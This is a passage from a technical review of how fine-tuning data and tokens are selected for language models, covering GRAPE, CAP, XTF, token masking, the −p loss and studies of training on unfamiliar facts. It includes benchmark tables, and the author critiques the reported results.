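The same paper's method, LOOM, does beat training on the whole batch. It favours examples whose gradients agree with those of the other examples in the batch. LOOM averaged 56.5 on Llama and 70.9 on Qwen, and when 20% of the responses were corrupted, only 3.6% of the examples it chose had corrupted responses. It uses the direction in which an example would move the model, which a loss doesn't measure.

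Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, removed the reference model altogether. They put three relevant held-out examples in the prompt and measured how far the loss on the candidate fell:

score = L(y | x) − L(y | x, held-out examples)

They used the scores as weights in the loss. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were closer in meaning to the target answers, and across eight combinations of model and dataset it preferred the weighted model to ordinary SFT in 71% to 85% of comparisons. The weighted model was about even with RHO-LOSS, with a win rate of 47% to 54%, but the new score added only about 1.5% to training time, compared with 10% for RHO-LOSS. Dropping low-scoring examples did worse than weighting them in all three versions the researchers tried. *ssToken* (2025) describes a version of excess loss for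 single tokens.

### The most probable response to each prompt

IFD and excess loss usually choose among examples with different prompts. GRAPE, from *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025), keeps every prompt and chooses among the responses to each. For each prompt x, a developer collects several responses, computes the probability p(y|x) of each response y under the base model, and keeps the most probable. Choosing a response close to what the model would already write is meant to teach the task while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

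The main controlled experiment used about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic. Six strong models supplied roughly ten extra responses per prompt, and the researchers removed those with wrong final answers. They then fine-tuned four base models on responses selected in different ways. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Base model | Original responses | All from Llama-3.1-405B | Three times as many, at random | GRAPE |
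|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE beat the responses of the strongest model in the group every time, and it beat a dataset three times as large. Its lead over the original responses for Qwen may be too large, because Qwen's two scores with those responses on the TheoremQA test are identical to those of the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that test, GRAPE still leads by 7.4 points, down from 11.6.

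A second experiment used 350,400 prompts from two public collections, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with about 1.03 million existing responses and no further filtering. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the responses GRAPE selected, 32.8 on random responses and 34.2 on all the responses. The researchers also trained on the least probable responses, which seems to be the row labeled "Highest" in their results table. If so, that baseline averaged 30.8, and scores for Mistral and Qwen also fell from the most probable responses to random ones to the least probable. The results are good evidence that, for a fixed set of prompts, responses that are more probable under the base model make better training data.

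But the rule fails when taken to its limit. A model's own responses are the most probable ones under that model, and Zhang, Dai and Peng tested something close to this by training base models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 36.8 to 29.4, and Mistral-7B's from 32.7 to 28.4. They attributed the drops to a loss of variety. GRAPE seems to need candidates from better models, so that even the most probable one contains something the base model lacked.

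On the ice question, GRAPE would keep the familiar answer. If that answer weren't among the candidates, it would keep the learnable one over the wrong one, unless the base model had learned the misconception. The published formula also doesn't correct for length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so the formula, taken literally, leans towards short responses.

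Selecting easy responses, as GRAPE does, need not conflict with selecting hard examples, as IFD does. A developer could choose difficult prompts and then, for each one, the response that is easiest for the model.

### Divergence inside the model

All the scores so far use the model's output probabilities. The Counterfactual Assimilation Profile (CAP), from *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, instead uses the internal states of the model's layers to try to estimate the assimilation gap described earlier. The procedure has five steps.

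1. Give the model the prompt and let it write its own response, choosing the most probable token each time, for up to 48 tokens.
2. Run the model on the prompt with the dataset's response, cut to 48 tokens, and again on the prompt with its own response.
3. At each layer, compare the internal states of the two runs position by position. The divergence is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
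4. Average the divergence over the first third of the layers, to get D_early, and over the last third, to get D_late.
5. Fit a straight line that predicts D_late from D_early across the whole pool, and score each example by how far it lies above the line:

CAP = D_late − (α + β·D_early)

The filter keeps the examples with the highest scores. The reasoning is that early layers mostly respond to differences in wording and format, while late layers also draw on stored knowledge. If two responses differ only in wording and format, D_early should be enough to predict D_late. Any amount by which D_late exceeds that prediction should reflect content that the model doesn't yet produce.

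Suppose the fitted line for the ice example has α = 0.10 and β = 1. If the learnable answer has an early divergence of 0.20 and a late divergence of 0.45, the line predicts a late divergence of 0.30, so CAP is 0.15. If the garbled answer has an early divergence of 0.60 and a late divergence of 0.50, the line predicts 0.70, so CAP is −0.20, even though its late divergence is higher than the learnable answer's.

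With this method, a mistake after the 48th token of a long solution can't affect the score. Extending the limit to 144 tokens improved the science result from 39.05 to 39.72 but lowered the code result from 35.37 to 31.71. The comparison also goes position by position, so an extra phrase at the start of a response misaligns everything after it.

### Where the rankings part

The next table collects the scores for the ice answers. The CAP value for the familiar answer assumes an early divergence of 0.10 and a late one of 0.15, and the value for the wrong answer assumes an early divergence of 0.15 and a late one of 0.38. The last column shows the accuracy grade, from 0 to 5, that a strong language model might give.

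| Answer | Perplexity | IFD | Excess loss | CAP | Generic grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 5 |
| Learnable | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Garbled | 365 | 0.90 | 0.0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong | 6.0 | 0.45 | −0.6 | 0.13 | 1 |

Highest-perplexity selection and IFD choose the garbled answer, GRAPE chooses the familiar one, and excess loss and CAP choose the learnable one. The generic grader rejects the wrong and garbled answers but can't distinguish the familiar answer from the learnable one.

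The wrong answer is the hardest case for CAP. A fluent false answer differs in content from the model's own response, just as a true but unfamiliar one does, and the formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. The value of 0.13 is an assumption, but there is no obvious reason it should be much lower. Excess loss rejects the wrong answer only because the reference model learned from correct explanations.

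This suggests using a generic check to remove wrong and garbled answers, then choosing among the rest with a score that depends on what the base model already knows. The Verilog filter and GRAPE's controlled experiment already do roughly this, since both test for correctness before they consult the base model.

### CAP against the other scores on Marin-8B

The main test of CAP used Marin-8B, a base model whose developers have published the sources of its pretraining data. This let the researchers build three pools from sources outside that data, with 80,000 examples each for mathematics, code and science. They used every method to select 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples from each pool. They then trained the model on each selection for one pass, with the same settings.

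The strongest competing method was LESS, a 2024 method that uses gradients to compute the direction in which each candidate would move the model. It does the same for a set of examples from the target task, then ranks candidates by how closely the directions match. Another competing method, k-center, selects examples from across the pool to cover different kinds of text, regardless of quality. QuRating was the generic rater. These are the results with 8,000 examples, and with the whole pool for comparison.

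| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (MMLU-Pro) | Average gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.11 | 30.49 | 32.55 | – |
| IFD | 66.34 | 28.66 | 38.27 | 3.04 |
| QuRating | 66.11 | 32.93 | 38.51 | 4.47 |
| Random | 69.37 | 30.49 | 38.19 | 4.63 |
| Perplexity | 68.92 | 32.93 | 37.72 | 5.14 |
| k-center | 70.58 | 32.32 | 37.08 | 5.28 |
| LESS | 70.81 | 35.37 | 38.39 | 6.81 |
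| CAP | 76.04 | 35.37 | 39.05 | 8.77 |
| Whole pool | 72.48 | 43.29 | 39.82 | 10.48 |

CAP has the largest average gain of any selection method, almost twice that of random choice. In mathematics, training on the tenth of the data that CAP selected worked better than training on the whole pool, and 4,000 examples were already enough to do so. IFD did worse than random choice, and on code it left the model worse than before fine-tuning, so consulting the base model is not enough by itself to make a filter good.

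CAP's lead over LESS comes almost entirely from mathematics, where it is 5.23 points, about three times the uncertainty due to the limited number of test questions. In science the lead is 0.66 points, which is within the uncertainty, and in code the two methods tie. HumanEval, a code benchmark, has only 164 problems, so even CAP's lead of 4.88 points over random choice amounts to eight problems. The published error margins match those expected from the number of test questions alone. They don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs with different random seeds.

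LESS also had an unusual advantage on code. In the configuration that the paper describes for its cost comparison, the target examples for code were all 164 HumanEval problems used in the test, with their solutions. CAP matched LESS without seeing those problems. But that configuration left out LESS's warm-up stage, so LESS may not have performed at its best. QuRating was also at a disadvantage, because it was built to rate web text for pretraining and here had to choose among worked solutions and programs.

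Code is also where selecting 8,000 examples clearly loses, scoring 35.37 against 43.29 for the whole pool. That gap is large enough to put the whole pool ahead of CAP on the three-subject average, 10.48 points to 8.77. One pass over the whole pool takes ten times as many training steps, so the extra training may explain some of the difference. When CAP could choose up to 60,000 code examples, its best score was 45.73, slightly above the whole pool. For code, then, CAP may be more useful for removing the worst quarter of a pool than for finding the best tenth.

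In a separate test, the researchers added random junk to a clean pool and scored 300 examples of each kind. Perplexity ranked the junk above every clean example, while CAP ranked it below 99.7% of them. This shows that CAP can distinguish unfamiliar content from text with no content, which a rule that favours high perplexity can't do. But perplexity separated the two groups perfectly, so discarding everything above a suitable perplexity would have removed all the junk with much less computation. Simple generic rules also catch a good deal of it. Adding fluent wrong answers would have been a harder test.

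### Does the best subset change with the model?

CAP's win over QuRating on Marin-8B does not show that the best subset depends on the base model. The 8,000 mathematics problems CAP chose might suit almost any model of that size. QuRating is only one generic rater, and a different generic ranking might be best for every model. The researchers also tested CAP on Molmo2-O-7B, which reads images as well as text. With 8,000 examples, CAP scored 46.15, against 41.76 for perplexity and 40.66 for random choice. CAP therefore works on a second base model, but the examples came from a different pool, so the result can't show whether the two models need different data.

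A direct test would score the same pool of examples with two base models, then train each model separately on the subset selected by its own scores and on the subset selected by the other's. If each model did best on its own subset, the value of the examples would depend on the model, but if both did best on the same subset, one model's scores would be better for selecting data.

GRAPE's results come closer, because it selected responses for four base models from the same pool, and each model did better with its own selection than with responses from a single strong model. But the four selections may have been much the same, since a plain, conventional solution is likely to be the most probable one under any of the models.

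Harada and colleagues trained ten base models on the same ten datasets. Five factors accounted for over 90% of the variation in how datasets affected test scores, and the effects were especially similar for models from the same family. Yet two datasets could have similar effects on one model and unrelated or opposite effects on another, and some models gained from almost every dataset while others gained very little. A dataset that helps one model is therefore a reasonable first guess for another. These comparisons between whole datasets can't show whether the same is true of the best tenth of a single dataset.

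## Should a filter drop the tokens a model already predicts or the tokens it finds unlikely?

A filter can also work within a response, masking some tokens and leaving the rest for training. Two 2026 conference papers choose which tokens to mask by their probability p under the base model, but they use opposite rules. Yang and colleagues mask tokens with p above 0.95, because the model has almost nothing to learn from them. Li and colleagues mask tokens with p below 0.2, or greatly reduce their influence, because a capable model is often right to give them low probability. Both papers report large gains on mathematics problems, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the conflict.

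### Rho-1 and Token Cleaning

Two earlier methods dropped both tokens the model already predicted and tokens it found unlikely. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, selected individual tokens during pretraining, which *ssToken* describes as the first such work on large language models. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of those tokens, stayed high for 11%, rose for 12% and fell noticeably for only 26%.

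Their filter scores each token by excess loss, as RHO-LOSS does for whole examples, using a reference model trained on cleaner text. Familiar tokens and random characters both score near zero. The researchers trained TinyLlama with the loss averaged over only the top-scoring 60% of tokens. TinyLlama then averaged 38.1 on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 after ordinary training on the same text. Some of that gain probably came from the reference model's training on half a billion tokens of curated and GPT-written mathematics, which the ordinary run never used.

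Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SFT in *Token Cleaning*. They fine-tuned a base model on 10,000 of their 50,000 examples to make the reference model, then kept the 60% of tokens whose loss had fallen most. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they ranked tokens across the whole dataset, so a poor example could lose all its tokens. For comparison, they also trained on a random 60% of tokens. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

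| Base model | All tokens | Random 60% | Highest-scoring 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Dropping 40% of the tokens at random lowered performance by half a point or less, while dropping the lowest-scoring 40% raised it by 1.1 to 2.2 points. So the choice of tokens matters, but not enormously. On the smallest model, keeping 50% to 70% of the tokens worked best.

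A falling loss is only a rough guide to a token's value. In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) used the same score and tried treating every token as useful if its loss was lower under the reference model than under the base model, and as harmful otherwise. This lowered performance. They got the best results when they treated 70% to 80% of tokens as useful, so some tokens whose loss had risen must have been worth keeping.

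### Masking the tokens a model already predicts

Yang and colleagues' method, XTF, needs no reference model. It uses the base model to give each response token three scores before training begins.

| Attribute | Score | Tokens that XTF masks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning importance | Attention on the token when the base model reads the prompt and response together | Scores below Q1 − (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles |
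| Knowledge novelty | 1 − p | Scores below 0.05, which means p above 0.95 |
| Task relevance | 1 minus the normalised distance from the token's embedding to the centre of the task's embeddings | The cluster with the second-lowest average score |

Attention is the set of weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the model takes its context into account, so a word's relevance score is the same wherever it appears in a dataset. XTF finds the clusters with an algorithm called Multi-Otsu, which places the dividing lines so that the clusters' averages are as far apart as possible. XTF keeps the lowest cluster, which mostly contains symbols that stand for spaces.

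XTF masks a token if it fails any of the three tests. Yang and colleagues reason that a word unrelated to the task, for example, doesn't help even if it is new to the model. They saw no sound basis for weighting the three scores in a single total. The training loss is the sum of −log p over the remaining tokens.

One of their examples uses a worked solution from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The solution contains "220 − 4 = 216". Given "220 − 4 =", the base model already assigns "216" a probability above 0.95, so XTF masks that token. The researchers argue that learning the reasoning matters more here than memorising arithmetic results.

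They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 to 3,000 training examples. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37.1% with ordinary SFT to 45.7% with XTF, and on medical research questions from 30.4% to 37.1%. The methods from *Rho-1* and *Token Cleaning* reached 40.5% and 41.0% on GSM8K, but the researchers had altered both in ways that may have weakened them. They trained Rho-1's reference model on part of the fine-tuning data instead of a cleaner dataset, and for Token Cleaning they used the model from the previous pass over the data as the reference.

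The novelty mask is the only part of XTF that tests whether the model already predicts a token. The researchers applied the masks separately and together to three models on the mathematics and medical tasks to see what each mask contributes.

| Masks applied | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7 |
| Attention | 32.0 |
| Relevance | 33.3 |
| Novelty | 34.5 |
| Attention and novelty | 36.1 |
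| Novelty and relevance | 36.3 |
| Attention and relevance | 36.9 |
| All three | 40.1 |

The last figure appears to be a mistake, since the six published scores behind it average 40.9. Novelty was the best single mask, and it improved on ordinary SFT in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.7 to 7.1 points. But the best pair of masks doesn't include novelty, and adding it to that pair accounts for 3.2 points of the total gain of 9.4. Most of XTF's advantage therefore doesn't depend on dropping tokens the model already predicts. The experiment also lacks the control that Pang and colleagues ran, in which the same number of tokens is masked at random.

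The threshold test is another reason for caution. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the researchers changed the number of tokens removed by each of the three masks by −3%, 0 or +3%, for 27 combinations. Accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 56.2%, with no visible pattern. The published setting scored highest, and removing 3% more tokens under all three masks came second at 55.7%. Changing only the novelty mask lowered accuracy to 50.5% when it removed fewer tokens and to 48.0% when it removed more.

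If the results were stable, such small changes to a filter would be unlikely to move accuracy by several points in both directions. The 27 results have a standard deviation of about 3 points, much of which may be ordinary variation between training runs. All 27 beat the 42.9% from ordinary SFT, which is good evidence that the masks help this model. But their average is 49.8%, so about 7 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than the published setting's 13.3.

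### Reducing the influence of unlikely tokens

Li and colleagues changed the loss itself. In classical theory, NLL is a good choice for a model that learns a simple task from scratch. A pretrained model instead starts with a prior, which is what it already predicts on the task. The responses it trains on can run to thousands of tokens, and a correct solution could have used different words for many of them. Requiring the model to reproduce every one may do more harm than good. The researchers therefore compared a family of losses with one adjustable number, a:

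loss = (1 − p^a) / a

As a approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the ordinary NLL. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, which trains the model in exactly the same way as −p. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(a−1), and the derivative of p with respect to the correct token's logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying them shows that the gradient on that logit has size

p^a (1 − p)

This weight is largest at p = a/(a + 1), so a larger a moves the emphasis towards tokens the model already gives a high probability.

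| Token probability p | NLL (a → 0) | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |

Moving from NLL to a = 1 removes most of the training signal from tokens the model finds unlikely and leaves the signal from near-certain tokens almost unchanged.

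The researchers tested these losses on three tasks. The first was mathematics, with worked solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath. Before training, the base models gave the tokens in those solutions an average probability of about 0.8. For medical reasoning, the averages were 0.50 to 0.59. The third task was a puzzle in which the model reads a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Pretraining data contains almost nothing like it, and the average probabilities were only 0.01 to 0.07. The table shows one model for each task.

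| Task | Base model | Mean p before training | Score before training | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

In mathematics, keeping NLL but masking every token with p below 0.2 did even better on this model, raising its score from 22.67 to 38.16. The mask and the −p loss each beat plain NLL on all four mathematics models. In medicine, the two losses roughly tied, although NLL was ahead by 1.3 and 1.7 points on the two Llama models. On the puzzles, NLL won with every model, and none of the models trained with −p solved any.

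Training with −p made the models worse at the puzzles. On a measure of how closely an answer resembles the right word, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 before training, 82.5 after training with NLL and 10.2 after training with −p. This may be because −p gives unlikely tokens so little weight. Under −p, a token with a probability of 0.01 has one twenty-fifth of the weight of a token with a probability of 0.5, whereas under NLL it has twice the weight. If nearly every letter of the answer is unlikely, −p trains the model mostly on other tokens, to which it already gives a moderate probability.

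The reversal also appears outside puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 16.1 with NLL and 11.5 with −p when fine-tuned on seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, such as Wolof and Zulu. A model specialised in programming scored 77.8 with −p and 74.7 with NLL. In mathematics and general instruction tuning, −p also did better relative to NLL as model size increased.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the mathematics data using only tokens in particular probability ranges. Training on only the most probable 10% of tokens gave better results than ordinary SFT on all of them. Training on only improbable tokens made performance drop sharply, and the researchers attribute most of NLL's weakness here to the least probable 10%. These results are hard to reconcile with XTF. The most probable 10% almost certainly have p well above 0.95, so the novelty mask would remove the tokens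 that were enough to beat ordinary SFT.

*ProFit* (2026) compares the two approaches. Training only on tokens above a probability threshold beat ordinary SFT at every threshold tested. Training only on tokens below the threshold never matched ordinary SFT, although it improved a little as the threshold rose and let in tokens with higher probability. XTF's novelty mask also keeps only tokens below a threshold, but a lenient one of 0.95.

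Others have masked unlikely tokens to keep a model from losing abilities it already had. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) builds on the finding that models forget less when they train on text written by a language model. The researchers got the same benefit from human-written answers by masking the high-perplexity tokens. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out unlikely tokens rather than from who or what wrote the text.

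### How much of the mathematics gain is sharper sampling?

Li and colleagues scored the mathematics tests by averaging 16 attempts per question at a temperature of 1.0, which means the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A long solution gives the model hundreds of chances to draw a poor token, so a model that concentrates its probability on the most likely token has an advantage even if it is no better at mathematics.

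The −p loss encourages that concentration. Suppose 60% of solutions continue with "so" at some point and 40% with "thus". NLL is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the average −p loss is lowest when it gives "so" a probability of 1. Masking tokens with probabilities below 0.2 should have a similar but milder effect, because it removes the training signal that maintains the probability of rare alternatives.

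This could also explain how training on the most probable 10% of tokens helps. Those tokens can't teach a model much mathematics, but they can make it put more probability on its top choices. The medical and puzzle tests used a temperature of 0, at which the model always takes its most probable token and gains nothing from this effect. The mathematics tests therefore differed from the other two in both subject and temperature. Rerunning them at temperature 0 would show how much of the 15-point gain remains. The pattern probably wouldn't disappear entirely, since NLL won by a very large margin on the puzzles and the language results agree.

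The paper's theory also depends on how noisy the labels are. It compares how fast each loss reduces the model's true error at the start of training. For a weak model, which it treats as guessing evenly among all tokens, NLL is faster. For a strong model, −p is faster, but only if the training token differs from the true one often enough. With perfectly clean labels, the same proof shows that NLL is faster for the strong model too. The argument for ignoring unlikely tokens therefore applies to data in which many of those tokens are mistakes or arbitrary choices. The results of a small test by the same researchers, which used deliberately wrong quiz answers, are consistent with this.

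### Why would masking near-certain tokens help?

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of XTF. It supposes that a fraction ε of the training tokens is noise and that the rest are what an ideal dataset would contain. Let g_core be the average gradient from the good tokens and g_noise the average gradient from the noise. The filter wrongly drops a fraction α of the good tokens and wrongly keeps a fraction β of the noise. The theorem measures an update's alignment by its inner product with g_core. If the filter's errors are random within each group, filtering raises the alignment by

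[ε(1 − ε)(1 − α − β) / Z] × (‖g_core‖² − ⟨g_core, g_noise⟩)

where Z = (1 − ε)(1 − α) + εβ is the share of tokens that the filter keeps. The gain is positive when the filter beats chance, so that α + β is below 1, and when the noise pushes less strongly in the good direction than the good tokens do. With 20% noise, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and noise at right angles to g_core, the alignment rises from 0.80 to 0.92 of its ideal value.

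The theorem applies to any filter that finds noise better than chance, but it doesn't establish which tokens are noise. If the unlikely tokens are the noise, it supports masking them just as well. It also uses an inner product to measure alignment, and an inner product grows with the length of the update as well as the accuracy of its direction. If the noise had no gradient, the update would already point the right way, but filtering would still raise the measured alignment because the average would be over fewer tokens.

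The paper limits the gradient from a single token to an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a separate lemma extends this limit to a set of near-certain tokens. At the 0.95 cut, the set's combined contribution to the average gradient is small, at most a constant times 0.05 times its share of all tokens. When this lemma is combined with the theorem, the novelty mask appears only as a small loss of alignment. The theory can explain why the mask does little harm, but not why it raised accuracy by 3.8 points when applied alone.

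Averaging is one possible explanation. In the researchers' GSM8K analysis, moving the novelty threshold by one percentage point changed the mask for about 2% of all tokens. That was more than 15% of the tokens masked at a threshold of 0.95, so the mask covered about 13% of tokens at most. As a hypothetical example, a 100-token response could have 13 tokens with p = 0.98 and 87 with p = 0.60, using 1 − p as the size of each token's gradient.

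| | Sum of 1 − p | Tokens in the average | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all tokens | 35.06 | 100 | 0.351 |
| Mask the 13 near-certain tokens | 34.80 | 87 | 0.400 |

The mask removes less than 1% of the total gradient. If the loss is a sum, training barely changes. If the loss is an average over the remaining tokens, each counts for 15% more, which is much like raising the learning rate.

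It is only a hypothesis that this happened in XTF's experiments. The paper writes its masked loss as a sum, but its theory assumes an average over the remaining tokens, and it doesn't link to code that would show which one the experiments used. Averaging is more likely, because the standard loss function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, skips tokens masked in XTF's way and averages over the rest by default.

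Even so, averaging probably explains little of the gain. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam or a close variant, as Li and colleagues did. Adam divides each parameter's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, so multiplying every gradient by 1.15 leaves the steps almost unchanged. Averaging could still have some effect because software averages one batch at a time, which gives extra weight to the remaining tokens in batches with many masked ones. Yang and colleagues also tried training for twice as long, which raised the mathematics average by 1.9 points and lowered the medical average by 0.5. XTF raised them by 8.6 and 6.7. Longer training isn't the same as larger steps, but this result makes it less likely that XTF helped only by making the updates larger.

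Another hypothesis is that, under Adam, near-certain tokens could change the model more than their gradients suggest, and masking them would prevent this. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way can produce a full-sized step in a parameter that other tokens hardly affect. The lemma extends to other ways of rescaling gradients, but only with an extra factor that may be large. Yang and colleagues report that gradients varied less once they removed these tokens, which is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

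The same property of Adam helps explain how Li and colleagues could train on the most probable tokens alone. These tokens have negligible gradients compared with harder tokens, but when the loss includes only them, Adam scales their gradients up to produce steps of normal size.

### What reconciles the two rules

The two rules act on different tokens, so a developer could apply both and train on the tokens with p between 0.2 and 0.95. The loss weights are compatible with this, because −p and NLL treat a token with p = 0.99 almost identically. *Rho-1*'s score also discards tokens at both ends of the probability range, although it uses a reference model to decide which unlikely tokens are worth learning.

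*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) provides some evidence for favouring tokens of middling probability. The experiments used models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Each run trained on 32 tokens per example, and only the rule for choosing them changed. Choosing in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token, reduced the loss on new text the most, but it lowered the average probability of correct tokens that weren't already near-certain. Choosing by p(1 − p) raised that probability the most but reduced the loss much less. Which rule looks best can therefore depend on the measure, though a compromise, p(1 − p)³, which peaks at p = 0.25, beat random choice on both.

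The choice also depends on how much the model already knows. If the model gives the tokens in a response an average probability of 0.01, dropping those below 0.2 would remove nearly the whole response. In a hospital's new drug protocol, it would remove many of the doses. One pass of the base model over a sample of the training data is enough to measure the average probability and see whether such a cut is safe to consider. Li and colleagues recommend this check but warn that a model can be confidently wrong, so a high probability can overstate what it knows.

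A more selective filter could distinguish between reasons a token is unlikely. Suppose a training token has p = 0.01. The model may have given 0.95 to another word, or it may have spread its probability evenly over a hundred words. Entropy, the average of −log p over the model's own predictions, separates the two cases. It is about 0.3 in the first case, if four other words share the remaining 0.04 equally, and 4.6 in the second.

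*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes a method that masks only tokens with low probability and low entropy, called confident conflicts, because training on them overwrites the model's confident predictions. This reduces forgetting but discards useful signal, so a later variant weights each token by its entropy instead of masking it. On the letter puzzles, such a filter should keep more of the answer than a cut at 0.2, provided the model's predictions are uncertain rather than confidently wrong. It would still hinder necessary corrections, such as learning the name of a new prime minister.

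Both 2026 papers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on NuminaMath solutions and tested it on the same 500 competition problems, which is the closest they come to a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues used 3,000 examples. XTF raised accuracy from 19.8% to 23.4%, and dropping the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity raised it to 23.6%. Li and colleagues used about 67,000 examples. Masking tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised accuracy from 17.6% to 24.4%, and the −p loss raised it to 25.3%. The amount of data and the training settings differ too much to rank the methods, but on this model, removing surprising text worked at least as well as XTF, even in Yang and colleagues' own experiment. Across all ten of their setups on this benchmark, however, XTF beat ordinary SFT by 4.6 points, while dropping high-perplexity examples did slightly worse than SFT.

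The results for near-certain tokens still conflict. Training only on these tokens beat ordinary SFT in Li and colleagues' experiment, which suggests they aren't noise, but masking them helped in all six of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, which suggests they aren't essential either. Both rules could be right if a model needs only a small number of such tokens to keep its output well formed, and XTF leaves enough of them in. A test could use one model and one dataset, with separate runs that mask tokens with probabilities above 0.95, tokens below 0.2, both groups, and equal numbers of random tokens. Each run would need several repeats and tests at temperatures of 0 and 1, since a three-point difference could otherwise come from chance or sharper sampling.

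## Are true facts the model does not know harmful training data?

Correct but unfamiliar facts are the clearest test of whether noise depends on the model, because the examples contain no mistakes and any harm must come from the gap between the data and what the base model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They found that unfamiliar facts do little harm until the model has learned them, and then damage its recall of other facts. Later studies found the same damage in newer models, along with ways to avoid most of it.

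### Sorting facts by the model's own answers

Gekhman and colleagues used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. They asked the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, each question with ten different prompts. Each prompt contained four solved examples about the same kind of fact. For each prompt, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, for 170 answers per question.

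| Category | 10 answers at temperature 0 | 160 answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
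| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

An answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct. In a manual check of 100 non-matching answers, 90 were wrong and the rest were paraphrases or differed in how specific they were. The Unknown label could also cover facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve. Fine-tuning seldom brought such facts out, though. No fine-tuned model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

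The boundaries between neighbouring categories are less reliable. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted the same facts twice without training the model in between. About 9% of HighlyKnown facts became MaybeKnown, and 14% of MaybeKnown facts moved to one of the two lowest categories. No fact moved between HighlyKnown and the two lowest categories, so the sorting is fairly reliable for a filter that separates only these extremes.

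### What happens as the model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples from 0% to 100%. No person, place or other subject appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test from what it already knew. Training lasted for 50 passes over the data, enough for the model to memorise every example. They also recorded the results when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes.

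The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the peak, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, removing them helped, and it helped more when there had been more of them. A linear regression summarises the pattern:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

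Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, also a drop of 4.2 points. Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from training, where the coefficient on u was −3.0.

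The researchers then trained on one category at a time, with equal numbers of examples, and compared the results with those from a natural mixture of all four.

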